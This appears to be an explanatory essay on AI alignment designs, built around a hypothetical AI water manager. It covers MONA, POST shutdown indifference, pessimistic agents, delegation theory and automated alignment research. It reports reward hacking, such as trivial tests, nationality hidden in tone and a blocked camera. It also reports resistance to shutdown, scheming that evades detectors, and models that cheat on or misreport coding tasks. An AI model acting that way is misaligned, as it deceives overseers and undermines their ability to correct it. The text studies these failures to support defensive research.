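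This bound covers the agent's whole lifetime, so it doesn't weaken with each decision as the quantiliser's does. It also bears on power-seeking because, with the same probability, the agent never pessimistically estimates that causing an unprecedented event would be a useful means to its ends. If nobody in the region has ever disabled an off-switch, a sufficiently pessimistic manager would expect to gain nothing from being the first.

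Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as its mentor, and it can do better. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and another worth 1/2, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

Nobody can compute the agent's choices except with very simple sets of hypotheses, so the paper proves theorems and reports no experiments. The theorems also assume that the true description of the world is among the hypotheses. The performance results hold only in the limit, so they don't show how long the agent would take to match its mentor.

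Over a century, the agent's decreasing need for its mentor becomes a weakness. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability that the agent asks for help falls towards zero, which reduces the mentor's workload but also lets the mentor's skills decline. If the worst drought on record arrived in the charter's seventieth year, the agent might turn for help to engineers who had hardly run a dam. The design also doesn't protect against the mentor's own mistakes. Once a mentor has drained one wetland, the safeguard against unprecedented events no longer covers draining wetlands.

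### Rewarding one step at a time

A system can learn to manipulate its own reviews if its training rewards long sequences of actions. Suppose the manager persuades the council to close the office that audits it, and its ratings rise because nobody finds its mistakes. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that come later, so it would make the manager more likely to do this again.

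*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method, "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", that removes this credit. The system learns to maximise only the reward for its current step, which combines the immediate result with an overseer's rating of how useful the step seems for the future. The manager would get credit for closing the audit office only if the council thought at the time that closing it was a good idea. The manager could still follow long plans, but their long-term reasoning would have to make sense to the overseer.

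Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three small settings. In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code and was rewarded if the code passed those tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but did better on a separate set of good tests, although both versions received the same kind of feedback at each step.

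In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision. The model with ordinary training learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. The MONA model scored about as well as a model can without using nationality.

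The third setting was a simple grid where an agent earned a reward for pushing a block into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it saw a block go in. Agents trained over longer horizons learned to obstruct the camera with one block so they could collect a second reward, but the MONA agent didn't. When the overseer's ratings were less accurate, the MONA agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well, but at some horizons it still did so without cheating.

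The cheating returned when the ratings depended on outcomes. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make a decision from each summary, then rated the summary by the result. The model soon learned to hide nationality in the tone again. A council might make the same mistake if it rated the manager's plans by running them through a simulator, even though this seems more objective than asking people.

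MONA has no effect on cheating within a single step. The manager still has a reason to make the current plan look better than it is, and a larger step gives it more opportunity to do so. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step no larger than people can evaluate accurately. They also accept a loss of performance. A system trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn a move like the one DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues thought this loss was too great for the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring for those instead.

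MONA has an advantage for a century-long mandate because training doesn't need results from sixty years ahead. The council can also consult the aquifer's history when it rates the next plan, because the new rating doesn't change the credit for earlier steps. But the manager's foresight can be no better than the council's judgement of its plans. If councillors begin to approve everything by habit, the manager will learn whatever faults they fail to notice in its plans.

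### Indifference to how long the system runs

Thornley, the philosopher who described the theorems about preferences over shutdown, also proposes a way around them. The theorems assume that an agent can rank any two possible futures. Thornley would train agents to rank only futures of the same length, a condition he calls "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST). Such a manager might prefer one future in which it runs for sixty years to another of the same length. But it would have no preference between a ten-year future and a sixty-year one, even if the longer one became much better.

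People's preferences have similar but smaller gaps. Someone may have no preference between becoming a musician and becoming a lawyer, even if the music job paid slightly more. A large enough increase in pay would give that person a preference, but no offer would close the gap in a POST-agent's preferences.

Thornley argues that, under some further conditions, such an agent acts as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when it would be shut down. Suppose the manager could spend one unit on lobbying that would halve a 1 per cent yearly risk of shutdown. An ordinary system with a discount factor of 0.999 would lobby, because its expected total would rise from 91 units to about 167. A POST-agent compares only futures of equal length, and lobbying would leave it with one unit less in each, so it wouldn't lobby.

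To train an agent to meet this condition, developers reduce its reward when it repeatedly chooses to run for the same length of time, and prevent it from remembering its earlier choices. The agent learns to choose between lengths at random, which is how Thornley defines having no preference. He and his co-authors found that this worked with simple reinforcement-learning agents, but a system that could run a waterworks would be far more complex.

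The condition is simple because it doesn't refer to human values. It should work even for an agent that wants only paperclips, so it could be useful when other safeguards have failed. For the same reason, it doesn't improve a bad objective. A POST-manager with the original charter would continue draining the wetland until somebody switched it off. It also wouldn't spend resources to keep the off-switch working, so it isn't fully corrigible. It might not accept a new charter while it was running, because a change of objective isn't a shutdown. The council might have to switch the manager off and start a new one each time it revised the charter.

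### Separate planners and staged spending

The engineer Eric Drexler favours separating planning from execution. AI systems would propose competing plans, and people would commit resources in stages. If the region needed a new reservoir, the council could ask three systems from different developers for a plan each, with checkable forecasts. Other systems would look for flaws in the plans before the council chose one and paid for the first stage, perhaps a survey and an option to buy the land. Contractors and narrow control systems would carry out the work. The council would release money for the next stage only if the results matched the forecasts.

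A planner's task ends when it delivers the plan, so it has much less reason to avoid shutdown or gather resources than a manager with a hundred-year charter. Competing plans can also reveal values that the council forgot to mention. If one plan drains the wetland and another saves it but costs 3 per cent more, councillors can see the choice and make it themselves, even if their instructions never mentioned the wetland.

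Carrying out a plan in stages, with a review after each, can limit the loss if the plan is bad. Suppose a bad plan would cost 100 units in ten equal stages, and each review has a 50% chance of detecting the fault. The council would then spend about 20 units on average before stopping. But if every reviewer misses the fault for the same reason, the council would spend all 100.

The design is slow, which could be dangerous in a drought or a power failure, and some commitments can't be divided into safe stages. Once the council floods the valley, cancelling the next payment won't bring back the villages. Fifty sensible projects could also lead the region in a direction nobody chose, because no planner is responsible for the whole century. Governments already buy large projects in a similar way, which suggests that the design is workable, but such projects still go wrong when officials don't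 want to admit that the early results are bad.

### Which designs would suit the region

The designs protect against different failures. The table compares them on errors in the objective, people's ability to correct the system, and what is most likely to go wrong over a century.

| Design | Tolerates an error in the objective? | Preserves correction? | Main weakness over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
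| Revised objectives | Yes, if people notice it in time | Relies on it but doesn't secure it | The manager moves faster than the reviews |
| Impact avoidance | Yes, for omissions the system can hold constant | Leaves less damage to undo | Nobody knows what to compare the region with |
| Quantiliser | Partly, up to 1/q times the trusted risk | Only if the trusted plans do | Risks add up and multiply |
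| Pessimistic agent | Yes, for sufficiently simple unprecedented harms | Yes, where interference would be unprecedented | Nobody can compute it, and mentors lose practice |
| MONA | Only if overseers recognise the harm in a plan | Removes the training incentive to weaken later reviews | Overseers' judgement declines |
| POST | No | Shutdown only | It gives no warning of when to shut down |
| Staged planning | Limits the loss at each stage | Yes, while people can still judge plans | Approval becomes a habit |

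In theory, the pessimistic agent would suit the region best, because its guarantee covers the agent's whole lifetime and includes harms nobody has thought of, but the council couldn't buy one. Among the designs the council might be able to build, staged planning seems best for reservoirs, power plants and long contracts, where the effects of one mistake can last for generations. MONA would be a sensible way to train the planners, since both designs depend on people judging a plan before they see its results.

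For faster daily decisions, a quantiliser based on the engineers' own records could set pump schedules, where a poor choice wastes some electricity and can be corrected the next day. It shouldn't decide how much water to draw from the aquifer, because small daily errors would accumulate there. The council could set a new objective for these operations each year and cap how far reservoir levels, prices and landholdings may change before the next review. POST training would also be useful if it worked in large systems, since it is meant to help when the other protections fail.

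Every part of this arrangement except POST requires people who can recognise a bad plan, so the council would have to keep training engineers even when it seldom seemed to need them. The council would also give up strategies too unusual for those people to understand, including some that might have served the region very well. The result is much closer to a series of one-year mandates than to the hundred-year charter.

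## When imperfect alignment is good enough to delegate

Even with staged planning and annual reviews, the council would rely on systems whose values don't quite match the residents'. People similarly let financial advisers manage their savings despite fees they would rather not pay, because they expect to end up better off. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) works out when the same reasoning justifies delegating to an AI system.

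One framework for this choice weighs the agent's accuracy, values and reach. Accuracy is how close its beliefs are to the truth, and reach is the set of actions and situations open to it, which may be wider than the principal's own. The principal is unsure about all three and usually has to choose before knowing which problems will come up. Whether to delegate depends heavily on whether the principal is handing over every possible decision or only a known class of them.

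### Handing over every decision

Suppose the region's manager shares the council's values exactly, faces the same decisions, and differs only in its beliefs. In the technical sense used in *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021), the council "values" the manager if, for every possible decision, it expects to do at least as well by delegating as by picking any option itself. The paper compares this to giving someone power of attorney.

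The council "totally trusts" the manager if, on learning that the manager's estimate of some quantity is at least t, the council's own estimate is also at least t. In symbols,

E_π[X | E(X) ≥ t] ≥ t

for every quantity X and every threshold t, where E_π is the council's expectation and E is the manager's. If the council hears only that the manager expects at least 40 million cubic metres of water to reach the reservoirs this winter, it must expect at least 40 million too. The same must hold for copper prices, the birth rate and everything else that could affect a decision.

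Dorst and colleagues proved that the council values the manager if and only if it totally trusts the manager (Theorem 3.2). An example shows why valuing the manager requires total trust. Suppose that when the manager values a dam at 10 million or more, the council expects it to be worth only 8 million. A buyer then offers just under 10 million for the site. The manager builds whenever its estimate is 10 million or more, and the council expects each of those dams to be worth almost 2 million less than the sale. The council would do better to sell the site without consulting the manager. Any failure of total trust makes a decision like this possible.

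The council can have total trust in the manager without copying its estimates. Suppose the council thinks a dry winter and a wet one are equally likely. The manager will put the chance of a dry winter at 80 per cent if the winter is going to be dry, and the chance of a wet winter at 90 per cent if it is going to be wet. On an even bet of one unit, the council expects to gain nothing by choosing for itself and one unit by delegating, because the manager, though less confident than it could be, always backs the right side.

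Total trust is still a very demanding condition. Dorst and colleagues show that it is equivalent to expecting the manager's estimates to be at least as accurate as one's own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. If the council is certain that a factory will close but thinks the manager may doubt it, the council does not totally trust the manager.

Theorem 3.4 allows the manager's values to differ from the council's as well. The council doesn't know exactly what the manager's beliefs and values are. It values the manager if and only if, whenever it would strictly prefer one act to another after learning them, the manager strictly prefers that act too. The two may disagree beforehand, since the manager may know more. Afterwards, the council's ranking of two acts can differ from the manager's only if the council is indifferent between them. The council must also then consider one event at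 least as likely as another whenever the manager considers it more likely.

The proof shows how any disagreement produces a decision that the council should keep for itself. Suppose the manager might turn out to care only about income, in which case it would drain the wetland and the council would want to save it. Consider two policies that both leave everything alone if the manager has any other values. If it cares only about income, one policy drains the wetland and the other saves it. The choice between them affects the outcome only in that case, and the manager would then choose to drain the wetland, so the council should make the choice. The theorem assumes that policies like these are among the possible decisions, an assumption Herrmann and colleagues call "richness". It also assumes that the manager is certain of its own beliefs and values.

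The theorem describes what the council needs if it wants a guarantee that covers every decision. A single disagreement violates its condition, however minor the consequences, so the theorem doesn't show that a slightly misaligned manager would be a bad one. A manager with small weighting errors like those in the earlier four-attribute example would violate the condition and could still be well worth having.

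### Handing over a known class of decisions

If the principal knows what kind of decision is coming, she can tolerate much more disagreement with the agent. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, she will get one bet on whether it rains, at odds she doesn't know yet. She thinks the chance of rain is 50 per cent, and the agent will put it at either 60 or 40 per cent. She considers the agent so underconfident that 60 means certain rain and 40 means none. She should delegate at any odds, because the agent's choice is never worse than the one she would make at 50 per cent, and is sometimes better. Yet if the bet won 10 cents in the rain and lost 90 cents otherwise, the agent would refuse it at 60 per cent, while she would accept it on hearing that figure.

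The online post *local trust*, which is about *Deference Done Better*, discusses similar forecasts and adds that the principal does even better if she can hear the agent's estimate, combine it with what she knows, and make the choice herself. An adviser may therefore be more useful than a delegate when there is time to ask.

In the Herrmann paper's main worked example, a box contains −5, 3 or 8, with equal probability. Alice receives the amount if she opens the box and nothing if she leaves it shut. Opening it yields 2 on average, so she always opens it.

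Bob can look into a different box first, which rules out one amount for Alice's. If he sees the −5, he opens Alice's box because both remaining amounts are positive. If he sees the 3, the remaining amounts average 1.5, so he opens it. If he sees the 8, they average −1, so he leaves it shut. Across the six equally likely combinations, Alice receives 3, 8, −5, 8, 0 and 0, an average of 2.33. She would average 2 if Bob always opened her box, so his information is worth a third of a unit to her if he shares her values.

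In the paper's version he doesn't. He has an even chance of getting a private bonus of 4 for opening the box, and otherwise he loses 3 by opening it. If he gets the bonus, he opens the box every time, so his information goes unused and Alice gets 2.00. If he would lose 3, he opens it only after seeing the −5, so she never loses anything but misses many gains, and she averages 1.83. Overall she gets 1.92, slightly less than she would get alone, so she shouldn't delegate.

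| Who decides | Alice's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Alice | 2.00 |
| Bob, with her values | 2.33 |
| Bob, with the bonus or cost | 1.92 |
| Bob, with the bonus or cost, if he can see into her box | at least 3.17 |

The last row is an addition to the paper's example. Bob's values are as distorted as before, but his information is now good enough to outweigh the distortion. A smaller distortion might not matter. Any bonus below 1 or cost below 1.5 leaves Bob's original decisions unchanged, so Alice still gets 2.33. The distortion's effect on Alice depends on how often it changes Bob's decisions and how much she loses when it does.

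Herrmann and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a score that subtracts gains from errors, so lower is better. They report −2.0 for Alice and −0.917 for Bob, but Bob's figure doesn't follow from their table of outcomes. His score is −1.83 using the table's labels, and −1.00 using the paper's formal definition, which doesn't count avoided losses as gains. Alice's score is better than all three of these figures for Bob.

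Another of the paper's examples makes a stronger case for delegating to a misaligned agent. The box now contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225. Opening it loses money on average, so Alice never does. Bob again looks into a different box, but he judges each gain or loss by its square root, so the large loss seems smaller to him than to Alice. He would still earn her about $22.92 on average, compared with $29.17 if he shared her values. The paper then adds a $50 fee and concludes that she should still delegate. That is wrong by the paper's own table, because the fee reduces her average to −$2.08 even if she pays only when Bob opens the box. On those terms, she should accept a fee of up to about $46.

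*Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) gives a stricter condition for a single yes-or-no decision in which the principal also designs a public forecast. Delegation is then optimal only if the principal would make the same choice as the agent after seeing the agent's information. This resembles Theorem 3.4, but the agreement has to cover only one decision.

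A short list of options can also make an imperfect objective safe over longer courses of action. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy "unhackable" if raising the proxy score can never lower the true one. In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If its proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, the robot never prefers a worse result to a better one. If the proxy counts only the attic, the robot prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth more to the owner.

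If the agent can choose any policy, including randomized ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true objective does, or if one of the two is constant and so ranks nothing. When the choice is limited to a finite list of policies, some inexact proxies are also unhackable, except in a degenerate case. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative, since, like Theorem 3.4, it counts even a trivial reversal in ranking as a failure.

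### What wider reach changes

So far, Bob has faced the same boxes as Alice. An AI agent with more abilities also faces different problems, so the principal has to compare the choices she makes in her situations with the choices the agent makes in its situations.

In the paper's example of reach, Alice gets one of three boxes at random. Opening them would pay an average of 2, 0 and −1.67 respectively. She leaves the last one shut, so her expected payoff is 0.67. Bob has the same beliefs and values, but he could get any of those three boxes or two others, worth 2.5 and 5. If all five are equally likely, her expected payoff from delegating to him is 1.90, so she should delegate even if he charges up to 1.23 each time. In the extreme case where Bob's worst option is better for her than her own best one, she would gain by delegating even if he were trying to harm her.

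Wider reach can also make delegation a mistake. Suppose Bob may also get a sixth box that costs Alice money but pays him a bribe, so he always opens it. If it costs her more than 5.5, she does better alone, even though Bob handles the other five boxes perfectly. A fully aligned agent can disappoint her too. If the two extra boxes were both bad, Bob would leave them shut, but they would take up two-fifths of his turns and lower her average to 0.40.

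The region's manager could negotiate with a thousand suppliers at once and get contracts that no human official could. It could also work out which residents to persuade, and how, before a vote on its own budget. Herrmann and colleagues mention sophisticated manipulation and high-stakes automated negotiations as possible results of wider reach.

Comparing expected payoffs is safer here than using the paper's score, which penalises a missed gain even when the agent's opportunities are much better than the principal's. Suppose Alice's only opportunity is a sure gain of 1, while Bob is equally likely to find a sure gain of 6, which he takes, or one of 8, which he refuses. Delegating raises her expected payoff from 1 to 3. But her score is −1 and his is 1, and lower scores are better, so under the paper's rule she should act alone.

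### Which case the region resembles

The hundred-year charter looks much more like handing over every decision than like the box. Nobody can list the decisions a manager will face in the charter's seventieth year. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares an AI system's objective to a contract that doesn't cover every contingency. A complete contract would align the agent with the principal in every possible state of the world, but *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) considers such a contract infeasible for AI systems in practice.

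Without a list of decisions, the council can't calculate its expected payoff, and a rare kind of decision could determine whether delegation is worthwhile. Suppose delegation gains the residents 2 units in 999 decisions out of 1,000 and loses them 3,000 units in the other. On average, they lose about one unit per decision. A council that had seen only the ordinary decisions would think the residents were gaining two units each time. If it could identify the dangerous kind and make those decisions itself, delegating the rest would be worthwhile.

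The manager's reach would also grow as it bought assets, gained technical abilities and took over work from people, so even a careful estimate of the decisions it faced in the first year would go out of date. Some of the new situations would result from its own earlier choices.

The council would struggle to learn from experience whether to delegate, because the region has only one aquifer and some results arrive decades late. Herrmann and colleagues simulated a principal who repeatedly chooses between acting and delegating, observes the payoff and adjusts. A standard learning algorithm settled on the better choice as long as payoffs didn't vary too much. But telling the distorted Bob's 1.92 from Alice's 2.00 with reasonable confidence would take about 27,000 rounds each of acting and delegating. Alice can tolerate that because she loses little by choosing wrongly. Herrmann and colleagues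 agree that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise. A failed trial that can't be undone also destroys option value.

These considerations give the council reason to favour the demanding theorem. The council could forgo a guarantee for some decisions and gamble that the unknown ones will go well on average. But it would have no good way to estimate that average, and one of the unknown decisions might end its power to correct the others.

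Limiting the scope and duration of delegation makes it feasible to estimate whether an imperfectly aligned manager is good enough. Years of records show what kinds of decisions arise in setting pump schedules, and how much a bad one costs. A manager that ignored the noise of night-time pumping might still save enough electricity to be worth using, and the council could check this against the records. A one-year mandate leaves less time for the manager's reach to grow, and the council can revise its estimate before renewing.

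There is also a mathematical case for shorter horizons. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines a planner with the right objective but a flawed model of how the world responds to its actions. If the planner can choose any policy, including ones that change over time, a model that doesn't rank all policies correctly will reverse the order of at least one pair, apart from trivial cases. The conditions that guarantee a safe proxy objective on a finite list of policies don't guarantee a safe model. But the paper derives a "safe horizon" within which an imperfect model meets a relaxed standard. Small errors have less time to build up over a short horizon. A forecast of water demand that overstates growth by 1 per cent a year is 1 per cent too high after a year and 64 per cent too high after fifty.

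The council could also limit what a manager knows and how often it acts. Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, study a designer who doesn't know whether an AI system is aligned. The designer fixes the share of each group that will receive a treatment and restricts the data the system can use to pick individuals. Suppose new wells would help half the region's farms by one unit each and harm the other half by the same amount. With full data and orders to drill on half the farms, an aligned manager would gain the region an average of 0.5 units per farm, and a hostile one would lose it 0.5.

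Now suppose the manager must drill on two farms in every seven, and its data can prove that a well will help but can never lower the chance that it will below 30 per cent. The best possible result is a gain of 0.29 and the worst is a loss of 0.11. These limits reduce the possible gain by a little over two-fifths and the possible loss by more than three-quarters. Fudenberg and Liang find that cautious designers should rely on the system only in groups where the treatment is about as likely to help as to harm, because the designer's own knowledge is least useful there.

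Such limits no longer help if the manager can use its other powers to get around them, because the old records then don't describe the decisions it will make.

### What the framework leaves out

Both theorems assume that the principal and the agent are Bayesian, meaning that they hold consistent probabilities and update them correctly, and that each chooses whatever has the highest expected value by its own standards. Language models don't reliably behave like this. In the fishery simulations, some models changed from reckless to careful after one sentence was added. Herrmann and colleagues argue that the results are still informative, because if universal delegation is this hard to justify with transparent, rational agents, it must be harder with opaque ones. That is plausible for an erratic system, but less so for one that recognises a hard case and returns it to the council, because the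 agent in the framework always makes the choice itself.

The scoring method covers only yes-or-no gambles in which refusing is always worth zero, so it can't represent a situation where every option is bad. For example, a manager might provoke a neighbouring region into threatening to cut off its power supply, and every possible reply would then harm the residents in some way. This omission is serious for the region because one danger of wider reach is that the agent may get its principal into situations she would never otherwise have faced.

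The framework also treats decisions one at a time, with sequences listed as future work. Opening one box doesn't change what the next one contains, but this year's pumping in the region determines how much water is left for next year, so each choice could pass the test on its own while the series ruined the aquifer. Skalse and colleagues do analyse sequences, but they deal only with errors in the objective and don't weigh these against an agent's better information or wider reach.

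Finally, the principal relies on her own beliefs about the agent, which may be wrong. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports experimental evidence that people expect AI systems to choose as humans would, and in particular as they themselves would. The paper also models a person who can delegate a decision to an AI system to avoid the effort of studying the decision herself. If she underestimates how far the system's choices differ from hers, she may delegate when she shouldn't. If the councillors assumed that the manager cared about the wetland because they themselves did, they could apply the framework correctly and still delegate the wrong decisions.

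## Must alignment be fully solved first?

The council can use old records to judge whether an imperfect manager is good enough to set pump schedules, but it has no records that cover a hundred-year charter. Some researchers conclude that nobody should give an AI such a charter until it is fully aligned. Others think this standard is too high, or that people could put off the choices that require it.

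### The argument for waiting

The case for waiting has four premises:

- irreversibility: the principal cannot undo the delegation;
- fragility: slightly wrong values lose most of what matters;
- no test: nothing the principal can try beforehand will show that the system's values are right;
- no middle way: no limited arrangement stays both safe and competitive.

If all four claims are true, the council needs full alignment before it delegates. It would have one attempt, and alignment that fell slightly short would be almost as bad as a complete failure. A trial period would not reveal the shortfall, and a smaller delegation would either go wrong or leave the region behind its less careful neighbours.

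Some of the premises are stronger than others. Irreversible harm is plausible under a long mandate with broad powers, because aquifers can collapse and skills can be lost, but not under a contract that the council can actually end every January. The fragility premise depends on how hard the system optimises and what kind of error its values contain. Doubts about testing are most serious for patient systems that can recognise a test. Staged planning and similar designs count against the last premise, though nobody has shown that they would survive strong competition.

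Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* describes an older version of the argument, about superintelligent AI, meaning AI far better than any human expert at almost every intellectual task. In this version, no external limits or internal scruples, such as a rule against lying, will restrain how hard the AI pursues its long-term goals, and it won't let anyone correct it. Unless those goals are exactly right, it will push the future to an extreme that has no value.

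Carlsmith takes none of these steps for granted. He thinks people can probably limit a superintelligent system's options to some extent, and that rules of conduct among its motives could help keep it safe. He doesn't want to give up on correcting it or shutting it down. He also finds the extreme form of fragility counterintuitive, because it requires the system to start with exactly the right values and exactly the right way of reflecting on them. He is unsure what the correct moderate version would be.

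Carlsmith's own standard for solving the alignment problem is lower. People meet it if they build superintelligent agents, can safely obtain the main benefits of those agents' abilities, and haven't lost control to AI systems that seek power against their designers' and users' intentions. They don't need a method that works for every more powerful system or keeps them safe forever. But Carlsmith excludes some uses that require complete alignment almost by definition, such as telling a system to rule the world and never accept correction. A hundred-year charter is uncomfortably close to that instruction. His standard would let the council take a superintelligent system's advice before alignment was complete, but it doesn't support signing the charter.

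### What follows from the premises

The conclusion doesn't follow even if all four premises are true. If no test the council can run beforehand will show that a system's values are right, the council can't tell a full solution from one that falls slightly short. That is a reason never to delegate, however much progress researchers make. The case for waiting also needs the premise that people could recognise a solution in some other way, perhaps from a theory of training good enough to predict which goals a system will learn.

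The argument also leaves out what happens if the council doesn't delegate. Suppose a future run on the right values is worth 100 and one run on slightly wrong values is worth 10. If the council thinks its system has a 20 per cent chance of having the right values, delegating now is worth 28 on average. Suppose also that waiting brings full alignment, worth 100, unless a disaster or a reckless rival first leaves the residents with nothing. Waiting is then better only if its chance of success is above 28 per cent.

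The claim that there is no middle way weakens the case for waiting. If a region that delegates cautiously falls behind its rivals, a region that delegates nothing will probably fall behind faster, unless they all agree to wait.

Whether alignment must be fully solved first depends on what is delegated and for how long. The argument that it must is strong for a permanent handover of everything, but weak for a one-year contract to run the pumps. A corrigible manager with imperfect values is a harder case. Its values might be disastrous if it pursued them without limit for a century, but the residents would lose much less if they could correct it in time. The dispute is therefore largely about whether corrigibility can last as AI systems become more capable and people do less of the work.

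### Leaving the alignment research to AI

A popular plan for reaching full alignment is to have AI systems do most of the research. People would align moderately capable systems well enough to trust them, then let those systems work out how to align more capable ones.

Supporters of the strict view reply that this handoff would be as dangerous as giving the research to aliens, and that it already requires solving the hardest parts of alignment. People would have to make sure that the AI systems don't produce "slop", meaning work that looks fine to a hurried reviewer but isn't. They would also have to make sure that the systems build successors that stay aligned, and that those successors do the same.

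Human feedback doesn't obviously solve the problem. Suppose a foundation with a mistaken view of AI holds an essay contest to find out what it is getting wrong, but its judges always choose an essay that reassures them. A system trained on those choices will learn to write reassuring essays. The foundation would need some other source of correction to get advice better than its own judgement.

The problem can arise even if AI systems have no bad intentions. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the research agents are not scheming, defined as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. In the plan it examines, each generation of agents helps people estimate the probability that the next generation is not scheming. If the estimate is reassuring enough, developers deploy the next generation and use it to help assess the one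 after that.

Researchers can't safely give a dangerous system a real chance to do harm, so they have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how far the results apply to the real system. Bowkis and colleagues call this a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, because it has no clear criteria for success and people make systematic errors when judging it.

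Mistakes by AIs doing research may be harder to catch than those by human researchers. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Some mistakes may also be too strange for anyone to look for. For example, an agent running a test for scheming might give a file a name that reveals the test to the model being examined. Current systems already misreport difficult work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45 per cent of cases on impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent. Reviewers can still spot many such errors fairly easily, but that may change as the work gets harder to verify.

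Correct findings can also add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose a new system is equally likely to be scheming or harmless, and ten studies examine it. Each study always clears a harmless system and clears a scheming system half the time. If the studies are independent and all ten clear the system, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1 per cent. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the theory is wrong, in which case the studies would clear any system. If all ten then clear the system, the chance that it is scheming is about 9 per cent.

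Most sciences eventually correct such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until later experiments and theory led them to abandon the idea. Alignment researchers may not get that opportunity, because one overconfident estimate could lead people to release a misaligned system before anyone found the error. This supports the premise that no test done beforehand is good enough. But Bowkis and colleagues don't rule out AI doing the research. They recommend studying whether skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to uncheckable ones, and finding better ways to break hard judgements into easier parts.

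Some alignment work is easier to check because public benchmarks can measure the failures it targets, such as deception and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Anthropic suggests automating this research, with an objective score replacing some of the fallible human judgement. This should speed up useful work, but a good score on a deception benchmark doesn't show how a system would behave if it managed a region's water.

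Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, thinks people have "a real shot" at automating the research safely. They would have to find a way to evaluate work that they can't test or formally prove, and either prevent scheming or get good research out of systems that scheme. They would also need enough time, data and computing power. He thinks failure at any of these is plausible. His first two conditions are close to what the strict view calls the core problem, so the two sides disagree more about how hard a safe handoff is to achieve than about what it requires.

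### Can small steps help?

Some defenders of automated research hope to keep each handoff small, so that no system has to check a successor very different from itself. A system that faithfully imitates three months of work by a top researcher could build and check one that imitates six months of work. That system could then build one that imitates a year, and so on up to decades.

Critics object that several three-month efforts can't always replace one six-month effort, because some ideas have to develop step by step in one mind. They also doubt that the first imitation would be honest. If developers detect signs of scheming and train the system until the signs disappear, they may only have taught it to hide its scheming.

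One reply is that developers could use a scheming detector only to accept or reject finished systems. Suppose half of all new systems scheme, and the detector catches 90 per cent of schemers without false alarms. If developers discard every system it flags and start again with a different training method, about 9 per cent of the systems that pass will be schemers. If they instead train the flagged systems until the detector no longer flags them, and this stops only half of them from scheming, about 28 per cent of the final systems will be schemers.

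Discarding is clearly better in this example, but its success depends on how many new systems are honest. If 99 per cent of new systems schemed, about 91 per cent of those that passed the same detector would be schemers. Developers who kept finding scheming would have a strong reason to stop, whichever method they used.

### Systems that improve their successors

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt gives the most detailed reply to the strict view. He defines deferring to AI systems as letting them do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, handling outside dangers and making strategic decisions. He argues that the first systems don't need perfect values or judgement if they are good enough to improve both in their successors.

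People would keep the long-run decisions about values, such as how to govern Earth and what to do with the cosmic endowment. The AI systems would stay corrigible to some group of people or human-run institution, which could change their instructions. Greenblatt prefers this to building a system that pursues good outcomes directly, because it keeps more options open. He therefore rejects the idea that deferring to AI must settle those decisions irreversibly. But he accepts that people would be placing a great deal of trust in the systems, and would be in serious trouble if the systems turned against them.

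He calls the range of good enough starting points a "Basin of Good Deference". The name suggests a bowl, where a ball released anywhere inside rolls towards the bottom. In a simple model, a number measures each system's flaws, the edge of the basin is at 1, and each successor's number is the square of its predecessor's. After five generations, a system starting at 0.9 has a descendant at about 0.03, while one starting at 1.1 has a descendant at about 21. The starting system can therefore have considerable flaws, but near the edge a small difference decides whether those flaws shrink or grow.

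Under this model, the reply doesn't fully answer the strict view. Developers might be unable to tell 0.9 from 1.1, because a system's ability to improve its successors is itself hard to check. Greenblatt acknowledges that even the AI systems might not know how much more work their alignment needed.

He suggests aiming for systems that are about as good as the best human experts at safety research, strategy and judgement, and that can stay aligned through the equivalent of decades of work. He would defer to systems that are only slightly more capable than the task requires, because more capable ones are harder to oversee and more likely to scheme. They would still work faster than people, perhaps more than thirty times as fast.

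Greenblatt tentatively puts the chance that these systems would manage the risks at over 90 per cent, given a good start and a lead of about a month over outside dangers such as less careful AI projects. The overall chance of success also depends on how likely a good start is. If developers had a 60 per cent chance of a good start and a bad start always led to failure, a 90 per cent chance of success after a good start would mean a 54 per cent chance overall.

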